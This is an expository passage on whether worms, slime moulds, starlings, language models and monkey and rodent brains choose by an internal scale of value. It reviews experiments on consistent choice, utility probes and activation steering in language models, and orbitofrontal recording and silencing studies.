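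Parsimony is a stronger argument when it is applied to everything an agent does. Sripada argues that an animal has to compare magnitudes of food and safety in order to learn. If so, supposing that it also uses those magnitudes to choose adds little to the explanation, whereas the same supposition would add a whole mechanism for an agent that never learns. How simple the explanation is therefore depends on what else the agent's internal machinery has to do, and choices alone provide only part of that information.

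## Consistent choosers whose workings can be inspected

Choices alone can't show that an agent has a process currency, but for a few organisms and programs, researchers can also inspect the internal workings and sometimes interfere with them. One of these organisms is the microscopic worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

### Setting prices for a worm

In the wild, *C. elegans* lives in rotting fruit and stems and eats bacteria. Some species of bacteria make it grow quickly, and others can kill it. Katzen and colleagues offered worms two edible kinds, *Comamonas* and *Bacillus simplex*. Worms grow faster on *Comamonas*. They can tell the two apart, since worms raised on one swallow more slowly when they are put in the other.

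The researchers clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid, each carrying one of the two foods. Its head was free and swung from stream to stream, as it does when the worm crawls. A worm swallows by contracting its throat, and each contraction, or "pump", produces an electrical signal, so the researchers could count the pumps it made in each stream over 12 minutes.

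The pumps served as money. Each one takes in about the same volume of liquid, so halving the density of a food doubled its price, because the worm needed twice as many pumps to swallow the same amount. A pump spent in one stream was not available for the other, so the worm also faced a trade-off. The researchers created seven budgets by changing the densities of both foods. Some worms pumped much more than others, so the researchers analyzed the share of pumps that each worm spent on each food.

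One group of worms had first spent about a day on a plate with patches of both foods, while the other, untrained group had eaten only ordinary laboratory bacteria. When the two foods were equally dense, both groups used more than half their pumps on the better one, and the trained worms favoured it more strongly. But when the better food was very dilute, both groups used most of their pumps on the poorer one. In a separate test with only one food, doubling the number of pumps needed to get the same amount of food cut the amount the worms ate to about a quarter.

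The average choices of both groups satisfied GARP. To check that this wasn't an accident of sampling, the researchers simulated 100 million data sets with the same averages and margins of error, and none contained a violation.

### Why the worms passed

The test was easy to pass, as Katzen and colleagues acknowledge. A worm that divided its pumps at random would have passed on these seven budgets 87% of the time. They therefore turned to a set of 11 budgets that economists have used with people, which a random chooser passes only 6% of the time. They used the worms' observed choices to predict what they would choose on these budgets, without testing any worms on them. The predicted choices passed in at least 98% of simulations.

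The experiment also didn't test any individual worm for consistency, because each worm faced only one budget. The result concerns averages over groups of 6 to 28 worms, and averages can be orderly when individuals are not, as Becker's random shoppers showed. Even a worm that ignored the food and swung its head evenly would satisfy GARP on any set of budgets. It would spend half its pumps in each stream at every price, and its meals would therefore maximise the product of the two amounts, although it had no preference. Unlike the real worms, it would not spend a larger share of its pumps on a food when its price fell. This response to price is better evidence than the GARP result that the real worms were evaluating the food.

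Katzen and colleagues prove that a worm's choices are consistent if it never reduces the share of its pumps that it spends on the better food as that food becomes cheaper relative to the poorer one. The inconsistent shopper in the apples and oranges example broke this rule by spending $2 of her $8 on apples when they were cheap and $6 when they were expensive.

To see why the rule works, suppose the better food is denser on Tuesday than on Monday, while the poorer food is denser on Monday. The two days' choices could contradict each other only if the worms ate more of the better food on Monday. But on Tuesday they spend at least as large a share of their pumps on it, and each pump brings in more, so they eat more of it on Tuesday. With only two foods, ruling out direct contradictions like this also rules out longer cycles.

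A worm can therefore pass GARP without storing a ranking of meals or comparing one meal with another. It only has to favour a food more when that food is relatively plentiful. The researchers suggest that this rule may be an adaptation that lets an animal with limited computing power maximise utility. Following the rule is sufficient but not necessary for passing GARP, since they also describe a human participant who broke the rule and still passed.

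### Steering by head bends

The worms pumped at almost the same rate in both foods. They ate more of one food by keeping their heads in its stream for longer, and the average angle of a worm's head closely matched its preference. *C. elegans* steers similarly when crawling towards an attractive smell, bending its head further towards the side where the smell is getting stronger.

Twelve pairs of sensory neurons near the worm's head respond to bacteria. Katzen and colleagues focused on one pair, AWC, because earlier experiments had shown that artificially activating it cuts a head bend short. AWC becomes active when food disappears, and the new recordings showed that it also becomes active when the better food gives way to the poorer one at the same density. When the researchers switched the foods every two seconds, AWC's activity rose and fell with each switch, fast enough to affect individual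 head bends. AWC could therefore help keep the worm in the better food by shortening its bends into the poorer one.

AWC also seems to be involved in learning. It responded more strongly to the loss of the better food in trained worms than in untrained ones. The researchers tested mutants with a defect in a gene that AWC and one other pair of sensory neurons need to work normally. These worms still preferred the better food, but training had no detectable effect on them.

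Other mutants, which produce much less dopamine, had a weaker preference for the better food, and training had no detectable effect on them either. They spent as much time on food as normal worms did, so the cause was not a lack of experience with it. Dopamine could be necessary for forming the memory of a food's quality or for acting on it later. The researchers tested these mutants by counting how many worms gathered on patches of each food, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mutants' choices would satisfy GARP.

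### Whether the worm has a process currency

If AWC carried a value signal, its activity should rise and fall with the value of the food. Katzen and colleagues fitted a utility function to the worms' choices and found no correlation between AWC's responses and the resulting utilities. They also found none with the worms' preferences or with more than a dozen other quantities related to value. AWC's response was strongest when the foods were equally dense and weaker when either food was denser. The researchers propose that AWC signals changes in food quality, which would be most useful when the worm can't use density to choose.

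AWC can affect where the worm's head goes, but it does not seem to carry the value of what the worm eats. Katzen and colleagues propose a model in which some of the other sensory neurons lengthen head bends when food arrives and others shorten them when food goes away. If their combined effect increases steadily as the better food becomes relatively denser, the worm will follow the rule that guarantees consistency. Nobody has yet tested this model by recording from the whole circuit and stimulating it while worms choose.

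Even if the model is right, it's unclear whether the combined signal would be a process currency. It would carry some information about which side was better at each moment, and the worm's movements would depend on it, which may be enough for Spurrett's broad definition. But the utility function fitted to the worms' choices scores whole meals, such as six parts of one food to four of the other, and nothing in the model represents a meal. The mixture a worm eats results from many separate head bends. The worm might therefore have a scale for where to point its head next without having one for whole meals.

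The shape of the utility function may not reflect the worm's tastes either. In the function, which fits well, the foods are imperfect substitutes, so each additional mouthful of one food is worth less than the last. Katzen and colleagues consider whether the worms eat mixed meals because they like variety, as such preferences would imply, or because they keep checking the other side in case something better appears. They also suggest that the worm's senses and muscles may be too slow to keep its head on one side, in which case part of the apparent taste for variety would come from a limit on how the worm moves.

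The researchers also ask what the worms might be maximising. They rule out the amount of the better food, the total amount of food and a simple estimate of growth, because a worm maximising any of these would have stayed in one stream as much as it could. They have no evidence yet for any particular alternative.

The researchers usually word their main conclusion carefully, saying that the worms behave "as if" they have an underlying representation of subjective value and try to maximise it. This claim is about a pattern currency. In their discussion they go further, arguing that an organism that maximises utility also maximises subjective value, "for it is reasonable to maximize only what is valued". That doesn't follow from the GARP result, since a worm swinging its head evenly would maximise a utility function without valuing anything.

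### A chooser without neurons

Consistent choice doesn't require a nervous system. Katzen and colleagues include slime moulds among the organisms with transitive choices, citing experiments that Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman published in 2011. Latty and Beekman studied *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell that creeps towards food and avoids light. They offered it foods that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit, so it sometimes had to accept more light to get better food. Its choices between pairs of options fitted a single ranking.

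The slime mould's preference for one food increased when Latty and Beekman added a third, inferior one. This resembles the attraction effect in human choice, and a fixed score for each food can't explain it. Latty and Beekman concluded that the slime mould evaluates each food by comparing it with the alternatives. An observer who had offered it only two foods at a time would have found a consistent ranking and could easily have inferred a fixed internal score for each food.

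The slime mould might still have a process currency. Its body pulses rhythmically, and the pulses speed up where it touches something attractive, which helps draw the rest of the cell that way. If the speed of the pulses depends on how good the food is, it carries information about value and helps determine where the slime mould goes. In this broad sense, a process currency could be a physical tendency spread across a cell, and the signal for one food could change when another food is nearby.

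### Starlings and the race between responses

In their work on starlings, Alex Kacelnik and colleagues question whether an animal choosing between two options must compare them, as realists often assume. They argue that a foraging bird usually meets one piece of food at a time and has to decide whether to take it or move on. Natural selection would therefore have shaped how readily the bird accepts each option by itself, and the bird may need nothing more to choose between two options at once.

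In the experiments, starlings learned that pecking differently marked keys brought food after different delays or in different amounts. On some trials only one key was available, and the researchers measured how long the bird took to peck it. On other trials the bird chose between two keys. According to the researchers' model, the response to each key takes as long to develop as it would if that key were the only one available, and the bird pecks the key whose response is ready first.

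Suppose a starling takes 1, 2 or 3 seconds to peck a red key shown alone, and 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 seconds to peck a green key shown alone, with each time equally likely. If both keys light up and the two times are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, and red is faster in six of them. The model predicts that the bird will choose red two thirds of the time and take about 1.7 seconds on average, which is less than the average of 2 seconds for red alone or 2.5 for green alone. If the bird had to weigh one key against the other, choosing should take longer than responding to a single key.

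The starlings' response times to single keys predicted their choices, and the birds did not take extra time to choose. This is evidence against their having compared the options before deciding, but it counts less strongly against their having an internal scale. A bird that responds faster to better options has an internal state for each option that varies with its value, and the race between the responses turns these states into a choice. The starlings may therefore have a process currency that works without any comparison of values.

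### Utilities fitted to language models

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers who have a copy of the program can record every number it computes and change those numbers while it runs, which they can't do with any animal.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, repeated the questions, and fitted each outcome with a utility that varied randomly around an average. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, a model should choose the first 84% of the time. The fit was better for larger models, and in the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples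 formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

The fitted utilities describe a pattern currency. To look for an internal scale of value, the researchers trained *linear probes*, formulas that predict an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model. In larger models the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did, so those numbers must carry information about the utilities. But a probe only reads the numbers, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose.

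Other researchers doubt that the choices are as consistent as they seemed. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same collection and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making 100 ladders of seven steps that differed in the intensity of a feature rather than in quantity. Models comparing two steps of the same ladder preferred the better one about 97% of the time. The researchers then had the models compare every step with 30 unrelated statements. A model with a fixed scale should choose a better step at least as often as a worse one, but on average this held across all seven steps in only 59.5% of cases.

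That is a strict standard, since a drop from 50% to 48% at one step counts as a failure. Still, the models mostly chose better steps more often, and for about 95% of the ladders, knowing the step helped predict choices the researchers had set aside. The results fit a rough or shifting scale better than a fixed scale or no scale. They also cast doubt on the claim that consistency grows with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini passed the strict test in 54% of cases and the larger GPT-5.4 in 41%, although letting the larger model reason before answering raised its pass rate to 59%.

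Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem with amounts of money. They asked six models what a described person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If the person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $220 for another, they should be indifferent between the two when the first costs $80 more. When the researchers asked the models for that difference directly, the answers persistently disagreed with the prices the models had given. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so these results are only indirect evidence about any scale behind the models' own choices.

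### Treating token scores as utilities

Before a language model produces a token, it gives every possible token a score called a *logit*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The same formula gave a 73% chance of taking coffee to the customer who valued coffee at 2 and tea at 1. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this formula is identical to one economists use for people who choose by noisy utilities, so they treat the logits as utilities that a researcher can read directly from the model.

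Logits help to cause the choice, since the program uses them to select its answer, but they need not measure value. A model that always picked the first option on a menu would give that option's label a high logit whatever the option was, and a model also computes logits when completing a recipe. The formula fits every language model that produces tokens this way, just as a representation theorem applies to the customer who chooses drinks alphabetically.

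Buchanan and Foster recognise that calling the logits preferences requires further tests. They had models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and almost always preferred one with a higher return and lower risk. But moving an investment elsewhere on the menu could change its score, and adding a clearly worse investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. The logits therefore depend on how the options are presented as well as on the options themselves.

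### Changing the signal inside a model

To find out whether an internal value signal causes choices, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the choices change too. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks, such as maths problems and requests for fiction, and fitted utilities to its choices. They then trained a probe, which predicted the utilities of new tasks well (correlation 0.87).

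The weights in this probe define a direction in which the model's internal activity can move. As the model read a pair of tasks, the researchers pushed its activity in that direction for one task and in the opposite direction for the other. The strongest push they reported raised the chance that the model would choose the favoured task to about 99%, and reversing the push lowered it to about 1%. A push of the same size in a random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that an internal signal that tracks the fitted utilities can control which task Gemma chooses.

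The signal depends on more than the topic of a task. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe rated harmful tasks above harmless ones, reversing its usual order. A probe trained on a separate program's representation of the same text did not reverse. However, the signal may reflect something broader than a preference for tasks, such as approval or agreement. The same probe also distinguishes true statements from false ones, and *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a single internal dimension that models use for both preferences and judgements of fact.

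Even if researchers can control a model's choices by amplifying a signal, its ordinary choices may not depend on that signal. To look for effects in ordinary choices, Gilg and colleagues copied internal activity from one run of the model into another. They found that activity at the end of the user's message, where the probe takes its reading, plays an important causal role in the choice. But that activity also carries a lot of other information, so the effect may not come from the signal itself.

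Evidence from other models is mixed. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which researchers pushed models' activity along a direction related to the incentives in strategic games. The push shifted two Qwen models' choices as expected, but its effects on a Llama model varied too much to show that it acted specifically on incentives. When the researchers had models generate choices afresh, they couldn't clearly distinguish the effect of this push from that of a random one.

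Gilg and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model than Gemma. Their probe predicted Qwen's utilities even more accurately, with a correlation of 0.94, but pushing the model's activity in the corresponding direction did not produce a comparable change in its choices. They suggest that this method may work differently in Qwen because only some parts of the model are active at a time. Researchers can therefore read Qwen's utilities from its internal activity, but they do not yet know whether the representation they are reading affects its choices.

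## What value signals in the brain establish

Neuroscientists looking for value signals in animals face the same difficulty as the researchers who probed Qwen, because activity that predicts a choice may not help produce it. They usually test a claim about a neural scale in three steps. First they offer an animal many choices to work out how much of one good it treats as equal to a given amount of another. Then they record from its brain and look for activity that rises and falls with those values. Finally they disturb that activity and check whether the animal's choices change as they would if its values had changed. The first step establishes a pattern currency, the second finds neural activity that correlates with it, and only the third shows that the animal uses that activity to choose.

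### An exchange rate between drinks

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between two drinks in amounts that varied from trial to trial. In one session, a monkey took water over Kool-Aid when the amounts were equal, but was roughly indifferent between one unit of water and four of Kool-Aid. A curve fitted to all its choices showed that one unit of water was worth about as much to the monkey as 4.1 units of Kool-Aid. This measure assumes that two units of a drink are worth exactly twice as much as one, as Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) state explicitly in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*.

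The researchers recorded 931 cells and compared their activity, in seven periods of each trial, with many quantities that it might reflect. Three of these quantities fit the activity of the cells as a group much better than the others did. *Offer value* cells varied with the value of one particular drink on offer, whether or not the monkey took it. *Chosen value* cells varied with the value of whatever the monkey took. *Chosen juice* cells varied only with which of the two drinks it took. The table shows what each kind of cell would register on three trials, with values in units of Kool-Aid.

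| Offer | Chosen juice | Offer value, water | Offer value, Kool-Aid | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 water or 2 Kool-Aid | water | 4.1 | 2 | 4.1 |
| 1 water or 6 Kool-Aid | Kool-Aid | 4.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 water or 6 Kool-Aid | water | 12.3 | 6 | 12.3 |

Chosen value cells are the clearest sign of a common unit. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that values one drop of grape juice as much as three drops of apple juice. A chosen value cell fires about equally whether the monkey takes the grape juice or the apple juice in those amounts. But a chosen value exists only once the monkey has chosen, so the monkey can't have based its choice on this signal.

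If the monkey compares values, the offer value cells are the better candidates for supplying them, but their activity is also easier to explain in other ways. The value of the water rises from 4.1 to 12.3 between the second and third rows only because there is three times as much water. A cell that registered only the amount of water would respond in the same way.

Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes an experiment that makes this explanation less likely. Monkeys chose between bundles, each containing some of two drinks. When a monkey liked two bundles equally, a single cell responded similarly to both, even though the amounts of each drink differed. When the monkey preferred one bundle, the cell responded more strongly to it, even if the other bundle contained more of one of the drinks.

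The signals also reflect more than the value of drinks. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review experiments in which orbitofrontal activity reflected trade-offs between the amount of juice and the delay before it arrived, or the effort needed to get it. In another experiment they review, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the activity varied with the value implied by this trade-off. Shizgal and Conover never tested whether rats value mates and sugar on the same scale, but this experiment is some evidence that monkeys value sexual images and juice on one scale. However, the recordings showed only that the signal was present while the monkeys chose.

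### Firing rates and fixed values

A scale explains consistency best if each option keeps its value when the alternatives change. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found that cells usually represented value this way. A cell that registered the value of apple juice responded the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. Choosing by fixed values rules out cyclic choices, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that this may be why animals' choices are usually transitive.

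They also argue that choices can form a cycle only if values depend on the menu. That is true if the animal chooses by value. The renter who ignored rent differences under $50 chose in a cycle without giving any flat a value, so her choices do not show that her values shifted.

However, the cells' responses can change with context. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, report that a cell can switch from responding to one good to responding to another when the context changes. The amount of firing that corresponds to a given value also changes. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that offer value cells responded less steeply to value when the range of values on offer was wider.

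Suppose a monkey values one drop of grape juice as much as three of apple, and the experimenter offers up to 2 drops of grape and up to 6 of apple. If the group of cells for each juice adds between 0 and 12 spikes a second over that juice's range, each drop of grape adds 6 spikes a second and each drop of apple adds 2. If the experimenter then offers up to 12 drops of apple, each drop of apple adds only 1. A brain that only compared firing rates would now treat one drop of grape as worth six of apple. The monkeys' preferences did not shift this way, so their brains must correct for the range somewhere between these cells and the choice. If there is a common scale, it consists of the cells' activity together with this correction.

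One finding also gave reason to doubt that offer value cells affect choices at all. When a monkey is nearly indifferent between water and Kool-Aid, it takes water on some trials and Kool-Aid on others, and a chance increase in the firing of offer value cells for water might be expected to make it more likely to choose water. *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2013) found no such relationship for offer value cells, though these close choices did correlate with the activity of chosen juice cells. The brain may average over so many offer value cells that chance changes in any one of them have little effect on the choice. Testing this required changing the activity of many cells at once.

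### Adding current

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, describe an experiment of this kind that their group published in 2020. Monkeys saw two offers of juice, one after the other, and then chose. While one offer was on the screen, the researchers passed a current of 25, 50 or 125 microamps into the orbitofrontal cortex. The current shifted the monkeys' choices, and the shift depended on the range of each juice's values.

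In the grape and apple example, with up to 2 drops of grape juice and 12 of apple juice on offer, one unit of value (a drop of apple juice) corresponds to 2 spikes in the grape cells and 1 in the apple cells. A current that adds 2 spikes to both groups therefore adds one unit to the value of the grape juice and two to the value of the apple juice, so the monkey should lean towards apple. If the experimenter widened the range for grape juice instead, the same current should make the monkey lean towards grape. A current that merely distracted the monkey, or made it more eager to drink, would not produce a preference that depended on the ranges.

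This comes closer than any of the recordings to changing the shopper's score for coffee and watching what she buys. It is good evidence that monkeys use value signals to choose between juices, but it is indirect, because a current excites whatever cells are near the electrode and the researchers inferred the role of offer value cells from the pattern of the shifts. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, also describes the stimulation as shifting choices towards the juice that appeared while the current was off, as if the current had disrupted the value of the other juice. So the current seems to have disrupted values in some conditions and raised them in others.

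At 125 microamps, stimulation also made choices noisier, meaning they depended less sharply on the amounts, but only when it came during the second offer rather than the first. Since the monkeys could compare the offers only after seeing the second, the current might have disturbed the comparison. But a current that strong can also affect nerve fibres on their way to other regions.

Ballesta and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 microamps, stimulating during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. The exchange rate between the juices stayed much the same in both cases. Choices became noisier only when stimulation came during the second offer. The monkeys made no more errors and responded no more slowly, and they didn't fall back on repeating their last choice or favouring one side. The researchers conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex helps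 to compare values as well as registering them. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, had recorded a signal that would suit this role. When the second option appeared, the activity of many cells varied with the difference in value between the two options.

Taken alone, the experiment with weak currents provides less evidence for a scale than the earlier one does. Disturbing any comparison, even one between places in a ranking, could make choices noisier. The shifts that depended on the range of values are harder to explain without magnitudes.

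### Switching the region off

In rats and mice, researchers can silence a brain region for a few seconds at a time by making certain nerve cells produce a light-sensitive protein and shining light on them through a thin fibre. This should show whether the animal needs the region to choose, but laboratories have obtained different results.

In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) trained six rats to choose between food pellets on touchscreens. The shape of a symbol showed the flavour, such as bacon or banana, and its segments showed how many pellets the rat would get. On average, the rats were indifferent between one pellet of the flavour they preferred and 1.649 pellets of the other. When the researchers silenced the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex, this ratio was 1.65, and the rats' choices became no noisier. If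 the rats had lost their valuation of the flavours but could still compare amounts, the ratio should have moved towards 1. The experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth.

The light did silence activity that affects behaviour, because it disrupted the same rats' performance in another task, in which each reward takes more work than the last. The same group had earlier silenced the outer part of the region during the pellet task, again without affecting the rats' choices. Gardner and colleagues suggest that several overlapping circuits support economic choice, so an animal can still choose without one of them. Alternatively, the rats may no longer have needed to evaluate the pellets, because they had met all 15 pairings of the six flavours during training and testing and could have learned how to respond to each.

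Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found the opposite. Their mice chose between water and sugar water by licking one of two spouts. Each drink had its own odour, whose concentration showed the amount on offer. When the researchers used light to silence the outer orbitofrontal area in seven mice, the exchange rate between the drinks rose in some sessions and fell in others, and all seven chose less consistently. The light had no effect on three mice whose cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. According to Ballesta and colleagues, the mice fell back on habits during the silencing, such as licking the same side or repeating their last choice.

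Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the area by exciting the cells that inhibit its other cells, which often shuts a region down more completely. That may explain part of the disagreement with Gardner's group. They also consider whether the species differ, or whether seemingly small differences between the tasks change how animals choose.

Species alone can't explain it, because Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found an effect in rats. The rats chose between blackcurrant and lemon water, using patterns on a screen that showed the flavour and amount. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex made 12 rats choose more noisily and changed their flavour preferences. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper region that receives signals from the orbitofrontal cortex, made six other rats choose more noisily but didn't change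 their flavour preferences. Silencing two other regions had no detectable effect.

| Experiment | Animals | What the researchers did | Exchange rate or preference | Noise in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballesta and colleagues, 2020 experiment | monkeys | stimulated at 25, 50 or 125 microamps | shifted according to the range of values | rose at 125 microamps during the second offer |
| Ballesta and colleagues, 2022 experiment | 2 monkeys | stimulated at 5 to 15 microamps | little change | rose during the second offer |
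| Gardner and colleagues | 6 rats | silenced the middle part of the region | 1.649 before, 1.65 during | no change |
| Kuwabara and colleagues | 7 mice | silenced the outer part | changed erratically | rose |
| Gore and colleagues | 12 rats | silenced the outer part | no longer matched usual preferences | rose |

Gore and colleagues also tested the rats without a choice, showing them one pattern at a time. The rats responded faster to patterns that signaled more to drink, even with the orbitofrontal cortex silenced. So they could still see the patterns and remember what they meant. This rules out the simplest alternative explanations of the effect on choice, but it also means that some information about reward size survives elsewhere in the brain. The region seems to be more important for choosing between rewards than for storing how large each one is.

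Silencing a brain region tests for an internal scale of value less precisely than shifting the region's signal does. An animal that chose by checklist would also choose badly if it lost the part of its brain it used to follow the checklist. The erratic exchange rates in Kuwabara's mice show that the silenced area helps keep their preferences steady, but not that it does so by representing values.

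### People with frontal damage

A patient known as EVR, who had damage to the lower part of his frontal lobes, could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) recount in *Economic and social values in the brain* that he compared the restaurants' menus, seating plans and management, drove to each one to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide. Cases like his led researchers to suspect that this part of the brain is needed for comparing options.

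In 2011 Nathalie Camille and colleagues tested the idea with GARP. They had people with this kind of damage choose between combinations of foods, and found that they violated the axiom more often than similar people without the damage. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take the result to mean that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex disrupts the ability to compute or compare any subjective value. They acknowledge that the patients' injuries were typically large, so the experiment couldn't show which part of the region was responsible.

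Their conclusion is too strong, because a person with an intact scale who made more mistakes in reading it would also violate GARP more often. Messimeris and colleagues found evidence of something similar when they reviewed studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the midline that overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. Only some of the studies detected inconsistent or cyclic choices, and the effects were small. When patients faced the same options repeatedly, their preferences varied more than other people's but remained "fundamentally transitive". Messimeris and colleagues suggest that the area keeps valuations stable over time, and that other regions can partly make up for its loss.

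Damage has a more consistent effect when the value of something changes. After eating their fill of one food, patients kept choosing the pictures associated with it. Barack describes an experiment in monkeys that separated two stages of adjusting to such a change. Silencing the back of the central orbitofrontal cortex while a monkey ate its fill of a food made it more likely to keep choosing that food afterwards, but silencing the same area after the meal did not. Silencing the front of the region had this effect only after the meal. The back therefore seems to update the food's value and the front to retrieve it. This is better evidence for stored information about value than an increase in noise is, although a stored ranking could also explain it.

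### Too many value signals

Researchers have found signals that vary with value in much of the brain, although one might expect an animal with a common scale to have it in one place. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites a dozen studies that found cells representing the values of offered and chosen goods in many regions. According to *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024), cells in the region that handles taste also reflect the subjective value of the juice a monkey has chosen. Even cells in the primary visual cortex respond differently depending on reward.

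Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, consider three explanations for why value signals appear in many brain regions. The regions might all be doing the same calculation, but they think this unlikely because the signals differ in detail. Value might instead adjust activity that has another purpose. For example, a cell in the visual cortex could respond more strongly to an object that predicts a reward because the animal is paying more attention to it. The cell's activity would then vary with value even though the animal wasn't using it to compare options. Or the brain might contain several decision-making systems, each with its own way of valuing options.

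Timing gives some support to the last explanation. In both monkeys and rats, signals related to value appeared in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region important for learning from reward, before they appeared in the frontal areas. In the monkeys, activity in the ventral striatum predicted the decision before the choice period began, while activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not. Stott and Redish also cite studies of rats with brain damage, which suggest that the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex have different roles. The rats needed the ventral striatum whenever they compared values, even to choose between one apple and three, but they needed the orbitofrontal cortex only when the kind of reward mattered, as in a choice between apples and oranges.

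An animal with many value signals might still have a process currency, since the currency could be spread over several brain regions. The signals are harder to reconcile with a single scale for everything. If two systems assign different values to the same options, something has to resolve the conflict, and Stott and Redish ask whether such conflicts cause some of people's irrational choices. When they wrote, nobody knew whether the different signals had to agree.

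These problems weaken the evidence from brain imaging, which Sripada cites to support his view. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list imaging studies in which people traded money against food, delay or risk, and activity in the lower frontal lobes followed the value of the options. But in imaging studies this activity often appears nearer the midline than it does in recordings from monkeys, and there it is hard to separate from activity related to bodily responses such as a faster heartbeat. Without an intervention, an imaging study can't show whether the activity reflects value or bodily responses, or whether it affects the choice.

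### What else the cells might register

Hayden and Niv object to the step from "these cells' activity varies with value in this task" to "these cells exist to represent value". The recordings establish the first claim, but they don't show that the cells' activity would vary with value in other tasks. Hayden and Niv think an animal that has learned how strongly to favour each action, without a cardinal scale of value, could produce the same recordings.

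Some of the recordings are hard to explain in this way. The formula that Ballesta and colleagues fit to such choices assumes that they depend on the ratio between the amounts. If so, a monkey that is indifferent between one unit of water and four of Kool-Aid should also be roughly indifferent between two of water and eight of Kool-Aid. It would be about as likely to take the water in both cases, but a chosen value cell would register about twice as much in the second, so the cell can't simply be registering how strongly the monkey favours one drink over the other. But it could be registering the monkey's excitement about the coming drink, which would also grow with the amount.

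A rival theory, which Niv helped to develop, holds that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the situation an animal is in and what could follow from it. Barack explains it with a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. If she goes now, she may reach the other side or end up in hospital, and if she waits, she stays where she is. On this theory, the region keeps track of these states and the chances of moving between them, and value is only one of the features it attaches to a state. This would explain why some cells there respond to the rule an animal is following. It also fits the finding that monkeys with orbitofrontal damage can still learn which objects bring rewards and remember what they learned before the damage, which is hard to explain if the region stores values.

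There is also evidence against the rival theory. In one task, monkeys had to choose from one group of pictures four times in a row and then switch to another, with nothing on the screen to mark the change. Monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage did this as well as healthy ones, even though the task required keeping track of a hidden state. Supporters of the two theories have since moved closer to agreement, and one proposal is that the region sets and updates the values of states. If that is right, the region carries information about value that the animal uses, as a process currency requires, but this information is tied to the situation and doesn't place everything on a single scale.

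### Firing rates and the economist's utility

If monkeys do compare values in the orbitofrontal cortex, some neuroeconomists would say that the brain computes utility. Paul Glimcher has called this quantity "hard" utility. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, who called it "true" utility in 2013, doubts that economists should build their theory on it. In traditional decision theory, utility only represents preferences and doesn't have to correspond to any physical quantity.

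An economist's utilities have to fit the choices an animal makes, but the values in its brain are only one cause of those choices, so the utilities can differ from the values even in a simple case. Imagine that a monkey's offer value cells register 4.1 for the water and 2 for the Kool-Aid, but the monkey always looks to the left out of habit and so chooses the Kool-Aid, which the experimenter has put there. An economist who describes the options only by their contents will infer that the Kool-Aid has the higher utility, even though the cells register a higher value for the water.

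Value signals in the brain also have features that an ordinal utility function lacks. A cell has a maximum firing rate, and the same rate can stand for a small reward in one session and a large one in the next. Gul and Pesendorfer would conclude that the cells are irrelevant to economics. A realist about process currencies needs only that changing the values in the brain changes what the monkey chooses, even if a habit sometimes overrides them.

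## Which parts of a common currency claim are empirical

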